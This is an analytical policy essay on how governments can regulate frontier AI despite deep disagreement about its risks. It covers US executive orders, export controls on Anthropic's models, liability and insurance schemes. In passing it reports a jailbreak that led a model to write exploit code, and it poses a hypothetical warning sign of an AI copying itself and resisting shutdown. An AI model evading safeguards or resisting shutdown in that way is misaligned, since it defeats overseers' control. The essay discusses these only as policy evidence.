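| Procurement exclusions | Barring a supplier from government work | Private customers can still buy |

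Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have supported the June action even less well than export controls did. A model's answers are arguably informational materials, which the act exempts, and the existing national emergency over communications technology was aimed at imports. The Supreme Court has also read the act narrowly, ruling in February 2026 that it does not let a president impose tariffs, as President Trump had been doing under it for about a year.

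### The 2023 reporting order

President Joe Biden was the first to use one of these powers on frontier AI. His *Executive Order 14110* (2023) cited the Defense Production Act to make companies report their training plans, protections against theft and safety test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The stated dangers were that such models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control.

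Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on forecasts, since no model had yet caused the kind of harm the order was meant to prevent. It invoked the Defense Production Act, and critics objected that Congress had written the act to supply the military, not to supervise software. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring regular reports from AI developers but never completed it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before any court had ruled on the objection.

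Reporting was among the least burdensome precautions available, and someone with a fairly low estimate of AI's stakes could have supported it. But it ended when a president with a different view took office, because legislators had never voted for it.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened both to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act and to exclude it as a danger to military supply chains. Anthropic replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated its models as essential and the other as a security risk.

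Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic in late February. The procurement laws he used let officials shut out suppliers who might sabotage or subvert government systems. The department argued that Anthropic could interfere with its models during a military operation, but did not publicly show that the company had ever tried. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work at almost the same time. By May the department had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so it did not depend on Anthropic.

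Anthropic could at least challenge the measures in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, finding that the government had probably punished the company for making their disagreement public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel exclusion under a second law. The administration was still defending its actions in court in August, according to the Center for American Progress.

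This dispute was mostly about whether a supplier or the government should decide how the military uses the technology, not about the stakes. Both sides thought the technology was important. But the dispute affected how people interpreted what the government did next.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Until then, the Trump administration had opposed almost all AI regulation. On 2 June, Trump signed an order allowing voluntary federal vetting. He had postponed one signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier out of concern that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

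Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, whom the government can help choose. The section on frontier models ends with a statement that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

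The order cites no act of Congress as authority for vetting AI models. Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that without one the president could not lawfully have made vetting compulsory, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. A voluntary scheme avoids that problem, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

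Both the test and the threshold are secret. One reason for secrecy is that a published list of dangerous hacking abilities could help attackers and let developers train a model to stay just under the threshold. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that any trigger, secret or public, should only start a wider review that includes dangerous abilities, changes made after training and how many people the model will reach.

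### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards.

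The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could also write the code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but a rival or a government laboratory could easily check it.

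If Anthropic is right, withdrawing the two models removed almost none of the risk, because an attacker could have used another model. The expected benefit, prL, would then be close to zero even for someone who thinks AI-assisted hacking is extremely dangerous. The best defence of the order is that officials had a few hours or days to decide whether one jailbreak would lead to others that exposed the abilities of Mythos. A short halt while they found out could have been reasonable. They may also have had secret evidence, though they have not said they did.

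The legal case for the order was weak. Lutnick cited two rules. One covers sales that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Both rules apply only if using a model counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

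The department could answer that a foreign company can *distil* a model, training its own system on the model's answers, and so gain the technology without seeing the model's internal values. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can slowly work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but export law does not treat giving a foreigner the running version as releasing the source code.

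Export controls are hard to challenge in court because Congress exempted them from most of the judicial review that applies to government agencies. A challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had already sent Lutnick twelve questions, to be answered by 26 June, in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls.

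On that day Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again. He reserved the right to change the controls if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, a week after the lawsuit began.

By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. Anthropic agreed to much of this while its best products were off the market, although the June order had invited companies to offer early access voluntarily.

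Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. It was also hard to tell whether they feared the model or disliked the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports the same suspicion about their motives and notes that the department could have ended it by publishing its reasons. Secrecy therefore does harm even when officials are sincere, because people who might have taken the danger more seriously think less of the government instead.

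### Licensing without a licence

In late June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request to an American company before a release. Officials cited security concerns but published no evidence about the model.

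OpenAI complied on 26 June but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration approved a wider launch on 7 July. The public got the model two days later. No law required the delay. OpenAI had no order to appeal, and a customer would have had little to challenge in court.

The delay lasted only 13 days, which was worth accepting if there was any real chance of a dangerous flaw. But OpenAI received the request while its main rival's best model was still unavailable, and Conner argues that this made participation voluntary in name only. In his view, the order, the export controls and the request together amount to a licensing system, though none of them does alone. A company can still refuse, and by Just Security's argument it might win in court. But a company that hopes for government contracts, or has its next model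 almost ready, has strong reasons to comply.

Officials reportedly finished the framework for voluntary access in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

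When the rules are secret, the public cannot tell how dangerous the government assumes AI to be. People who think the stakes are enormous want the tests to be strict enough, and people who think the stakes are ordinary want officials to leave harmless models alone, but neither group can check whether this is happening.

### One office's changing estimate

Every federal measure since 2023 has depended on what the president and a few officials believed at the time. Trump's public statements changed from month to month in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). About two weeks later he hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

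On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal policy, keep the United States ahead in AI and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the vice president and the treasury secretary are also members. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

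In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed any robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

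These statements do not strictly contradict each other. A person can dismiss the risk of extinction, worry about hackers and dislike regulation at once, and politicians adjust what they say to their audience. But a company deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on a model has to guess which of these views will govern the model's release. The task force does little to reduce this uncertainty, because all its members work for the administration and it answers to the president. The executive can tighten or abandon the policy without asking Congress, as it could with the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research.

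### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, addressed a similar problem after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed letting a president use emergency powers without legislative approval for a week or two. The powers would then lapse unless a majority of the legislature approved them for two months. A second two-month period would need 60% of the votes, a third 70%, and every later one 80%.

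Bruce Ackerman wanted presidents to be able to act at once while making it steadily harder for an emergency to become permanent. Under his plan, opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and the government would have to show those committees its evidence, including secrets.

American law does almost the reverse. A president can renew a declared national emergency every year with a short notice, and Congress usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to end one, because the president can veto the attempt. For more than four decades, presidents renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The 12 June letter didn't need a declared emergency, because export controls rest on a permanent law. To cover cases like this one, Congress would have to attach Ackerman's rule to any order that takes an AI model away from the public.

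The table applies the rule to the June order, assuming that the president could act alone for a week.

| Period | Share needed | Votes in the House | Votes in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 19 June | None | – | – |
| To 19 August | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| To 19 October | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| To 19 December | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Each later two months | 80% | 348 | 80 |

Lutnick would have had to defend the order to Congress by 19 June, one day after the four House members sent their questions. Those members could have made their votes depend on his answers. Members would have wanted to see the Amazon report, and someone would have asked whether other models could do the same things. The order might have passed anyway, since few politicians want to vote against a security measure in its first week. But the public would still have learned the government's reasons eleven days before the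 controls ended.

The rising majorities also help when members disagree about the stakes. Suppose the break-even probability for keeping a model off the market is 3.5%, and members vote according to their own estimates of the danger. If slightly more than half of them put it above 3.5%, the order survives the first vote. To survive the fourth, it needs the votes of four-fifths of each chamber, including many who began as sceptics. Officials who want to keep the power therefore have to produce evidence that raises the low estimates, which they should be able to do if the danger is real and shows itself.

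People with high estimates can object that a danger may be real without being visible. After six months, 21 senators could end a justified restriction because nothing had gone wrong, even if the restriction had prevented the harm. Ackerman would answer that emergency powers are meant to give the government time. If the danger is permanent, Congress can use that time to pass an ordinary law, which needs a smaller majority, though the Senate's rules usually require 60 votes even for that.

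Conner similarly wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. With an override, a restriction continues if Congress does nothing, whereas under Ackerman's rule it ends. This difference could matter more than any other detail, because a divided legislature often does nothing. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if Congress sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

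### Is a legislature fast enough?

The usual objection to such schemes is that legislatures are too slow. A stolen model can spread around the world in hours, but Congress has spent years discussing AI without passing a general safety law. Few members of Congress could judge a technical report on jailbreaks within a week.

Under Ackerman's rule, however, the president acts first and the legislature votes afterwards. Congress can also move quickly when it has to. It authorised military force on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks. That authorisation also supports Ackerman's other concern, because it had no end date and presidents were still relying on it two decades later.

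An emergency restriction that lapses unless Congress votes to keep it works well for a model that a company runs on its own computers. If the restriction lapses, the company switches the model back on, and officials can switch it off again if new evidence appears. Such a restriction works badly for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall the copies. If the danger was real and the restriction lapsed only because Congress was slow, the damage would be permanent. Congress could reduce this risk by committing to vote within a fixed number of days, as it already does for some trade agreements, so that a restriction would end only if members rejected it.

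A harder problem is that the rule applies only to orders. The White House held back GPT-5.6 with a request, which has no legal force that could lapse. If Congress limited the formal powers, officials might rely more on informal pressure, which gives Congress nothing to vote on and often leaves no document to publish. Companies would feel less pressure to comply with a request, though, if they knew that any order threatened to enforce it would have to survive a vote within a week.

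## Which institutions both sides can accept

An emergency order lets a government act before the parties agree about the danger, but it puts a few officials in charge. The other designs differ in who bears the burden, who is protected and who has the power to judge.

| Design | Cost if the low estimate is right | Protection if the high estimate is right | Does warning come before harm? | Who judges | After a change of government |
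|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded containment (recombinant DNA) | Moderate, then falling as tests reassure | High against accidents, none against weapons | Not needed, because the rules start strict | A funding agency and its advisers | Lasted for decades, mostly by loosening |
| Commissioned risk assessment (gain-of-function research) | Low | Low unless someone acts on it | Unlikely, because accident records are poor | Consultants, then officials | New officials can ignore it |
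| Funding ban (gain-of-function research) | High if the categories are broad | High in funded laboratories, none elsewhere | Not needed | Officials who classify grants | A president can lift it |
| Adjustable treaty (ozone) | Low at first, rising with the evidence | High | Yes, but the damage lasts for decades | Expert panels and a majority of members | Very durable |
| Official damage figure (US climate policy) | Depends on the figure | Depends on the figure | Not needed, because the figure is a forecast | Experts chosen by the White House | New administrations rewrite or drop it |
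| Fixed target (British climate policy) | Moderate to high | High if governments meet it | Not needed | Parliament, an independent committee and the courts | Survived several, now at risk |
| Contingent clause (AI companies) | Very low | High on paper, low if the parties renegotiate | Essential | Usually the parties themselves | Little effect; new investors matter more |
| Disclosure law (AI) | Low | Low at first | Only if companies must report near misses | Companies set the standards, officials enforce them | Durable unless Congress overrides the states |
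| Emergency order (AI) | Low if rare and brief, high if officials abuse it | High if it comes in time | Essential | The president and a few officials | A new president can drop it |

These scores are rough judgements, because most of the designs appear in only one or two cases and some were used on easier problems. The ozone treaty scores best, but its benefits were about 170 times its costs, so many weaker treaties would also have looked good to both sides.

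The clearest pattern, in the last column, is that rules have tended to last where changing them requires consent from outside the executive, such as from other countries or a parliament. The recombinant DNA rules are an exception, because they lasted even though officials could have scrapped them at any time. Officials kept relaxing them as the evidence came in, which left opponents with little to campaign against.

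### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Both sides may accept a design only because each expects it to do something different. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. Economists usually assume that if everyone prefers one policy to another, society should too, a rule known as the *Pareto principle*. Mongin objected in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) that people can want the same policy for reasons that cannot all be right.

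Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour that has modernised fast. Some of the poor country's citizens think their way of life is backward and want the bridge because they expect an influx of foreign goods to end it. The rest love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra convenience. One group will get the opposite of what it hoped for. Mongin concluded that an organisation offering to pay for the bridge should give the citizens' unanimity no weight.

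The algebra is short. Suppose a policy leads to outcome c if some event happens and to outcome d if it does not, while the alternative does the reverse. A person who gives the event probability P, and values the outcomes at U(c) and U(d), prefers the policy when

(2P − 1)(U(c) − U(d)) > 0.

The product is positive when both brackets have the same sign. So someone who thinks the event is likely and prefers c will vote the same way as someone who thinks it is unlikely and prefers d.

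Opposing sides can also accept the same voting rule when each expects to win under it. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), the supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them, so both are happy to require a two-thirds majority. The proposed risk-benefit test for gain-of-function research appealed to both sides for a similar reason.

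### The no-betting condition

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a way to separate sound agreements from spurious ones. Everyone involved must prefer the deal, and there must be some single belief, which none of them has to hold, at which all of them would still prefer it.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. If each stakes a dollar on their own view, both expect to gain 33 cents. Their deal is a bet and fails the condition, because one wins exactly what the other loses, so they could not both expect a gain if they agreed on the probability.

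An entrepreneur and an investor can disagree just as much and still make a deal that doesn't depend on their disagreement. The entrepreneur gives her company a 90% chance of success, but can't afford to risk her own money. The investor gives it 30%, and puts in $1 million for half of a possible $9 million profit. He gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so he should invest at any probability above about 18%. If they both put the chance at 50%, for instance, they would still want the deal, because he can bear the risk more easily than she can.

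OpenAI's profit cap combined the two kinds of deal. The low-estimate investor in the earlier example put in $10 million and thought the cap would cost $0.9 million on average. The investment as a whole passes the test, because it would be profitable at either party's estimate and OpenAI got the capital it needed. If OpenAI had separately paid the investor $2 million to accept the cap, the investor would have expected to gain $1.1 million, and a founder with the high estimate would have expected the nonprofit to gain $898 million. At any shared estimate, one side's gain would equal the other's loss, so the cap on its own is a bet. As the outcome of a bet becomes clearer, one side wants to get out, which may be partly why OpenAI's investors pressed for ordinary shares.

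Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues suggested a stricter test in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (2013), under which each party must believe the deal is good for everyone involved. They imagined an entrepreneur who must work 16 hours a day for three years. Her investor is glad to fund her, but he thinks her chance of success is too low to justify the sacrifice and would advise his own daughter against it. The deal fails the stricter test because he doesn't believe it is good for her, even though it passes the no-betting test.

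If two parties value outcomes the same way and share the costs, a precaution passes even the stricter test when its break-even probability is below both their estimates. The disclosure law in the earlier example had a break-even probability of 0.05%, so a party with an estimate of 0.12% and a party with an estimate of 20% would each think the other was right to support it.

Two of the no-betting condition's inventors, Gilboa and Samuelson, argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that it may be too narrow for people who can't reduce their uncertainty to a single probability. People who share a range of probabilities can still agree for conflicting reasons, as two politicians do in an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025). There may be no perfect rule. Mongin and others proved that when people's beliefs differ, a planner who maximises expected value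 and always respects unanimity must adopt one person's beliefs or values. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar problem even for planners who treat beliefs more flexibly.

Averaging the two estimates does not avoid these problems, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric average of the odds gives 1.7%. A planner considering a precaution that is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 5% would adopt it using the first average and reject it using the second.

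A probability judgement that everyone shares can still mislead. Mongin imagined an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then say whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even (zero or two). Anyone who drew a white ball will assume that the other person drew a black one and say no. If both say no, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is even. A regulator therefore needs to know the evidence behind the experts' estimates, because the combined evidence may support a conclusion that none of them reached alone.

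### Agreement without a shared theory

Cass Sunstein takes a kinder view of people who agree for different reasons. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more specific. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he added that people sometimes agree on an abstraction, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it requires.

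The citizens who wanted Mongin's bridge had also made an incompletely theorised agreement, but it was a bad one because one group would regret it once the bridge was open. A company's promise to let employees report dangers is different, because someone who worries about fraud and someone who worries about extinction can both be satisfied with how it works. Parties can therefore test an agreement by asking whether each of them would still want it after seeing its effects.

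Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased software, to cooperate with those who worry about much more powerful future systems. They argued that such an agreement makes sense if the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They suggested four subjects: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on the use of AI to manipulate citizens. One group might support limits on manipulation because it fears companies that exploit personal data, and the other because it fears a government that uses AI to make its values permanent.

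Stix and Maas supported their case with two historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles agreed on specific policies, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues and persuaded officials, which helped to produce the 1972 treaty limiting such missiles. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003, which reduced their field to a caricature, and Stix and Maas think the researchers missed a chance to influence policy. These examples are suggestive, but the missile treaty also served both superpowers' own interests.

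In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures and angered many people who worked on present harms. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that the camps differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to escape human control. It also finds that they share some beliefs, including that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously enough. That belief could lead both camps to accept audits, but it could not bring them to agree on a pause, which seems justified only to people who think the danger is fairly high.

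Stix and Maas admitted that an incompletely theorised agreement has three weaknesses. It can break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It can also be too vague to commit anyone to anything, like a promise that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas therefore recommended agreeing on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

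### Plans that work in many futures

*Robust decision making* goes further and puts off the argument about probabilities until analysts have tested the options. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes using computers to test a plan against a very large number of possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the parties first agree on assumptions and then calculate the best policy. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, recommend reversing those steps so that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the assumptions.

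Hurricane protection in New Orleans illustrates why the usual order often fails. Analysts' estimates of its benefits ranged from $0.6 billion to $140 billion, depending on what they assumed about climate change, risk and inequality. The highest estimate was more than 200 times the lowest, a slightly wider gap than the one between the sceptical and concerned AI forecasters.

In another example, four experts disagree about future rainfall and timber demand in a forested valley that needs flood protection. One plan gives the best results if the future resembles the past and the worst if the valley gets wetter. Two other plans do reasonably well in nearly every future. The local government can choose between those two without deciding which expert is right. It can also list lives saved, money spent and environmental damage separately, which avoids a dispute over how much money a life is worth.

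People who disagree about the climate in 2100 can all support London's century-long flood plan, because changes to the defences depend on measured water levels, which they can all check. About 1.25 million people and £200 billion of property lie on the Thames floodplain. Planners assembled several packages of walls, barriers and flood storage, and worked out how high the water would have to rise before each became inadequate. They review the plan every five to ten years and can switch packages sooner if the sea rises faster than expected.

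The same method runs into a difficulty when applied to AI. The table uses the two laws from the earlier example and shows each policy's *regret*, or how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have. "Catastrophe" means the $100 trillion loss would certainly happen without a law.

| Policy | Regret if AI is harmless | Regret if catastrophe is coming |
|---|---|---|
| No law | None | $4.99 trillion |
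| Disclosure law ($50 million, removes 0.1% of the risk) | $50 million | $4.89 trillion |
| Stronger law ($10 billion, removes 5% of the risk) | $10 billion | None |

An analyst who wanted to minimize the largest possible regret would choose the stronger law. A party that puts the risk at 0.12% would object that this gives an unlikely future as much weight as a likely one. That objection is reasonable, because anyone can make an expensive policy look robust by adding a bad enough future to the analysis.

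Kalra and colleagues allow for this by asking decision-makers, at the end, whether the conditions in which a plan fails are likely enough to justify changing it. That question is narrower than the original one and probably easier to discuss, but the parties' estimates of the likelihood may still differ by a factor of a hundred. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and even dangerous. Better planning can reduce that reliance for technologies with disputed stakes, but cannot eliminate it.

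### A trigger that moves both sides

The Thames plan works because its planners agreed in advance what a given sea level would mean. A similar *trigger* can bring an AI precaution into force. In the earlier example, the party at 20% wants the $100 billion precaution and the party at 0.12% refuses it, because its break-even probability is 1%.

Suppose they agree to adopt it if independent testers find a certain warning sign, such as an AI system that copies itself to outside computers and resists being shut down. Suppose also that both think the sign 20 times likelier to appear if the danger is real. When it appears, each party multiplies its odds by 20:

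0.0012/0.9988 × 20 ≈ 0.024, or a probability of about 2.3%

0.2/0.8 × 20 = 5, or a probability of about 83%.

Both parties' estimates are now above 1%, so both should act, even though the estimates still differ by a factor of about 35. To raise the lower estimate to 1%, the sign has to be at least 8.4 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

Both parties gain by agreeing in advance to act if the sign appears. Suppose it would appear in 60% of dangerous worlds and 3% of harmless ones. The low-estimate party sees a 3% chance of having to pay and expects a net benefit of about $4 billion. Unlike Ann or Bill, it would still want the deal if it adopted the other party's estimate. The high-estimate party would prefer to act now, which it values at $1.9 trillion, but it values the trigger at about $1.2 trillion if the precaution works as well later as it would today.

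If the sign never appears, the high-estimate party lowers its estimate only to about 9% and still wants the precaution. With the same ratio of 20, the sign would have to appear in about 96% of dangerous worlds for its absence to lower that estimate to 1%. A trigger can therefore persuade a sceptic more easily than it can reassure someone who is worried.

A ratio of 20 is also high for a single event. The forecasting project described earlier gave the example of an alarming event that would move a sceptic from 1% to 3.4%, which implies a ratio of only about 3.5. Three independent signs of that strength would multiply the odds by about 43, but signs of the same danger are seldom independent.

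### How triggers fail

A trigger is useless if the harm comes before the warning sign. If some signs come too late in dangerous worlds, a timely sign is also weaker evidence of danger, because it is less likely to appear in those worlds. The table assumes that some warnings in dangerous worlds come only after the catastrophe.

| Warnings that come too late | How much likelier a timely sign is if the danger is real | Low-estimate party after the sign | High-estimate party after the sign |
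|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 times | 2.3% | 83% |
| Half | 10 times | 1.2% | 71% |
| Three-quarters | 5 times | 0.6% | 56% |

In the last row, the low-estimate party would again refuse to act. The parties would have to agree in advance on how often a warning is likely to come too late, which is one of the things they disagree about most.

Disputes over the test can do as much damage. If testers wrongly reported the behaviour in 12% of harmless worlds instead of 3%, a positive result would be only five times more likely in a dangerous world than in a harmless one, and the low-estimate party would stay at 0.6%. An honest sceptic could therefore agree to the trigger and then reject the result. The parties could reduce these disputes by trying the test on systems whose behaviour is already known, publishing its error rate and having a second team repeat any positive finding. The agreement should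 also specify what happens when the result is unclear, as it was when Anthropic could not rule out that one of its models had crossed a biological weapons threshold.

The sign also has to measure the right thing. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants at a January meeting on advanced AI thought definitions based on benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work on its own for long periods or change military outcomes. These abilities matter more than test scores, but people can argue for months about whether a system has them. A declaration of AGI would be a worse trigger, because Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe the threshold for AGI as unknown and perhaps unknowable.

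Whoever has to pay for a precaution has a reason to redefine the sign that triggers it just before that sign appears. Microsoft and OpenAI switched from defining AGI by what it could do to defining it by a profit figure, and Anthropic narrowed a security standard days before it took effect. If the high-estimate party thought there was an even chance of such a change, the trigger would be worth half as much to them.

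The low-estimate party has the opposite fear, that a worried regulator might loosen the definition until the sign had a 30% chance of appearing even if the technology were harmless. That party would then expect the agreement to cost it about $30 billion for a benefit of about $7 billion. Each side is safer if neither can change the definition alone, an outsider decides whether the sign has appeared, and the precaution takes effect unless a large majority votes to stop it. The Montreal Protocol's members protected their 50% cut in CFCs in much this way. Ackerman's rule of rising majorities could then determine how long the precaution stays in force.

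### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability doesn't require the two sides to agree on the size of the risk or on what counts as a warning sign. A company that harms people has to compensate them, so managers who believe their product is safe expect to pay little, and managers who think it is dangerous have a reason to take care. A legislator who thinks the risk is small can support liability because it should cost little if the harm never comes, though lawsuits over smaller harms can still be expensive.

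But no company can pay for a $100 trillion loss. A company worth $1.4 trillion could pay at most 1.4% of it. The $100 billion precaution would therefore save its shareholders no more than $140 billion, even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. Their break-even probability is about 71% instead of 1%, so managers who put the danger at 20% and thought only about liability would refuse the precaution. Legal scholars call a company in this position *judgment-proof*. Liability also couldn't be enforced after an extinction, because there would be nobody left to sue.

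Legislators often require companies to buy insurance if they couldn't pay for the damage they might cause. An insurer loses money if it prices the risk too low, so it has a reason to inspect its customers. If the chance of a $10 billion claim is one in 10,000 a year, the insurer needs at least $1 million a year in premiums to cover it. If the chance is one in 100, it needs $100 million. The premium gives a government an estimate of the risk from someone with money at stake, although insurers estimate risk well only when they have plenty of past claims to study.

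Nuclear power is the closest precedent. In the 1950s American insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and companies would not build on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy that cover, added $500 million from the government and limited total liability to the sum of the two. Operators of large reactors now buy $500 million of cover each. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and the law leaves Congress to decide what else to do for the victims. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065.

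People who think a huge accident is practically impossible see this cap as a way to let a useful industry exist at no cost to taxpayers. Those who think such an accident is plausible see it as a subsidy, because the companies keep the profits while the public carries the worst of the risk. Critics have long asked why an industry so sure of its safety needs a limit. Defenders answer that investors won't risk a whole company on even a remote chance of ruin, and that insurers can't price an accident that has hardly ever happened. Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish how likely the accident is.

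Removing the cap on liability would not have produced the missing money. Japan set no limit on what a nuclear operator owed, but the 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, and the government had to rescue the operator. The American pool has been tested only by smaller accidents, such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

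The shared pool may still have made reactors safer, because each operator stands to pay for the others' mistakes. Later in 1979 the American industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, though fear of stricter regulation was probably a stronger motive than shared liability. AI companies could form a similar pool. A pool of $16 billion would cover a serious cyberattack, which both sides might think possible, but only 0.016% of the $100 trillion loss they disagree about.

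Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts use smaller accidents to make companies pay for risks too large to insure. Suppose an AI system causes $100 million of damage in a way that had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion loss. The company would owe an extra $10 billion for the risk it took. This would give managers a reason to worry about catastrophes they could never pay for. But a court would have to estimate that probability, and expert witnesses for the two sides could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100. The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first.

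### Cheap enough for one side, too weak for the other

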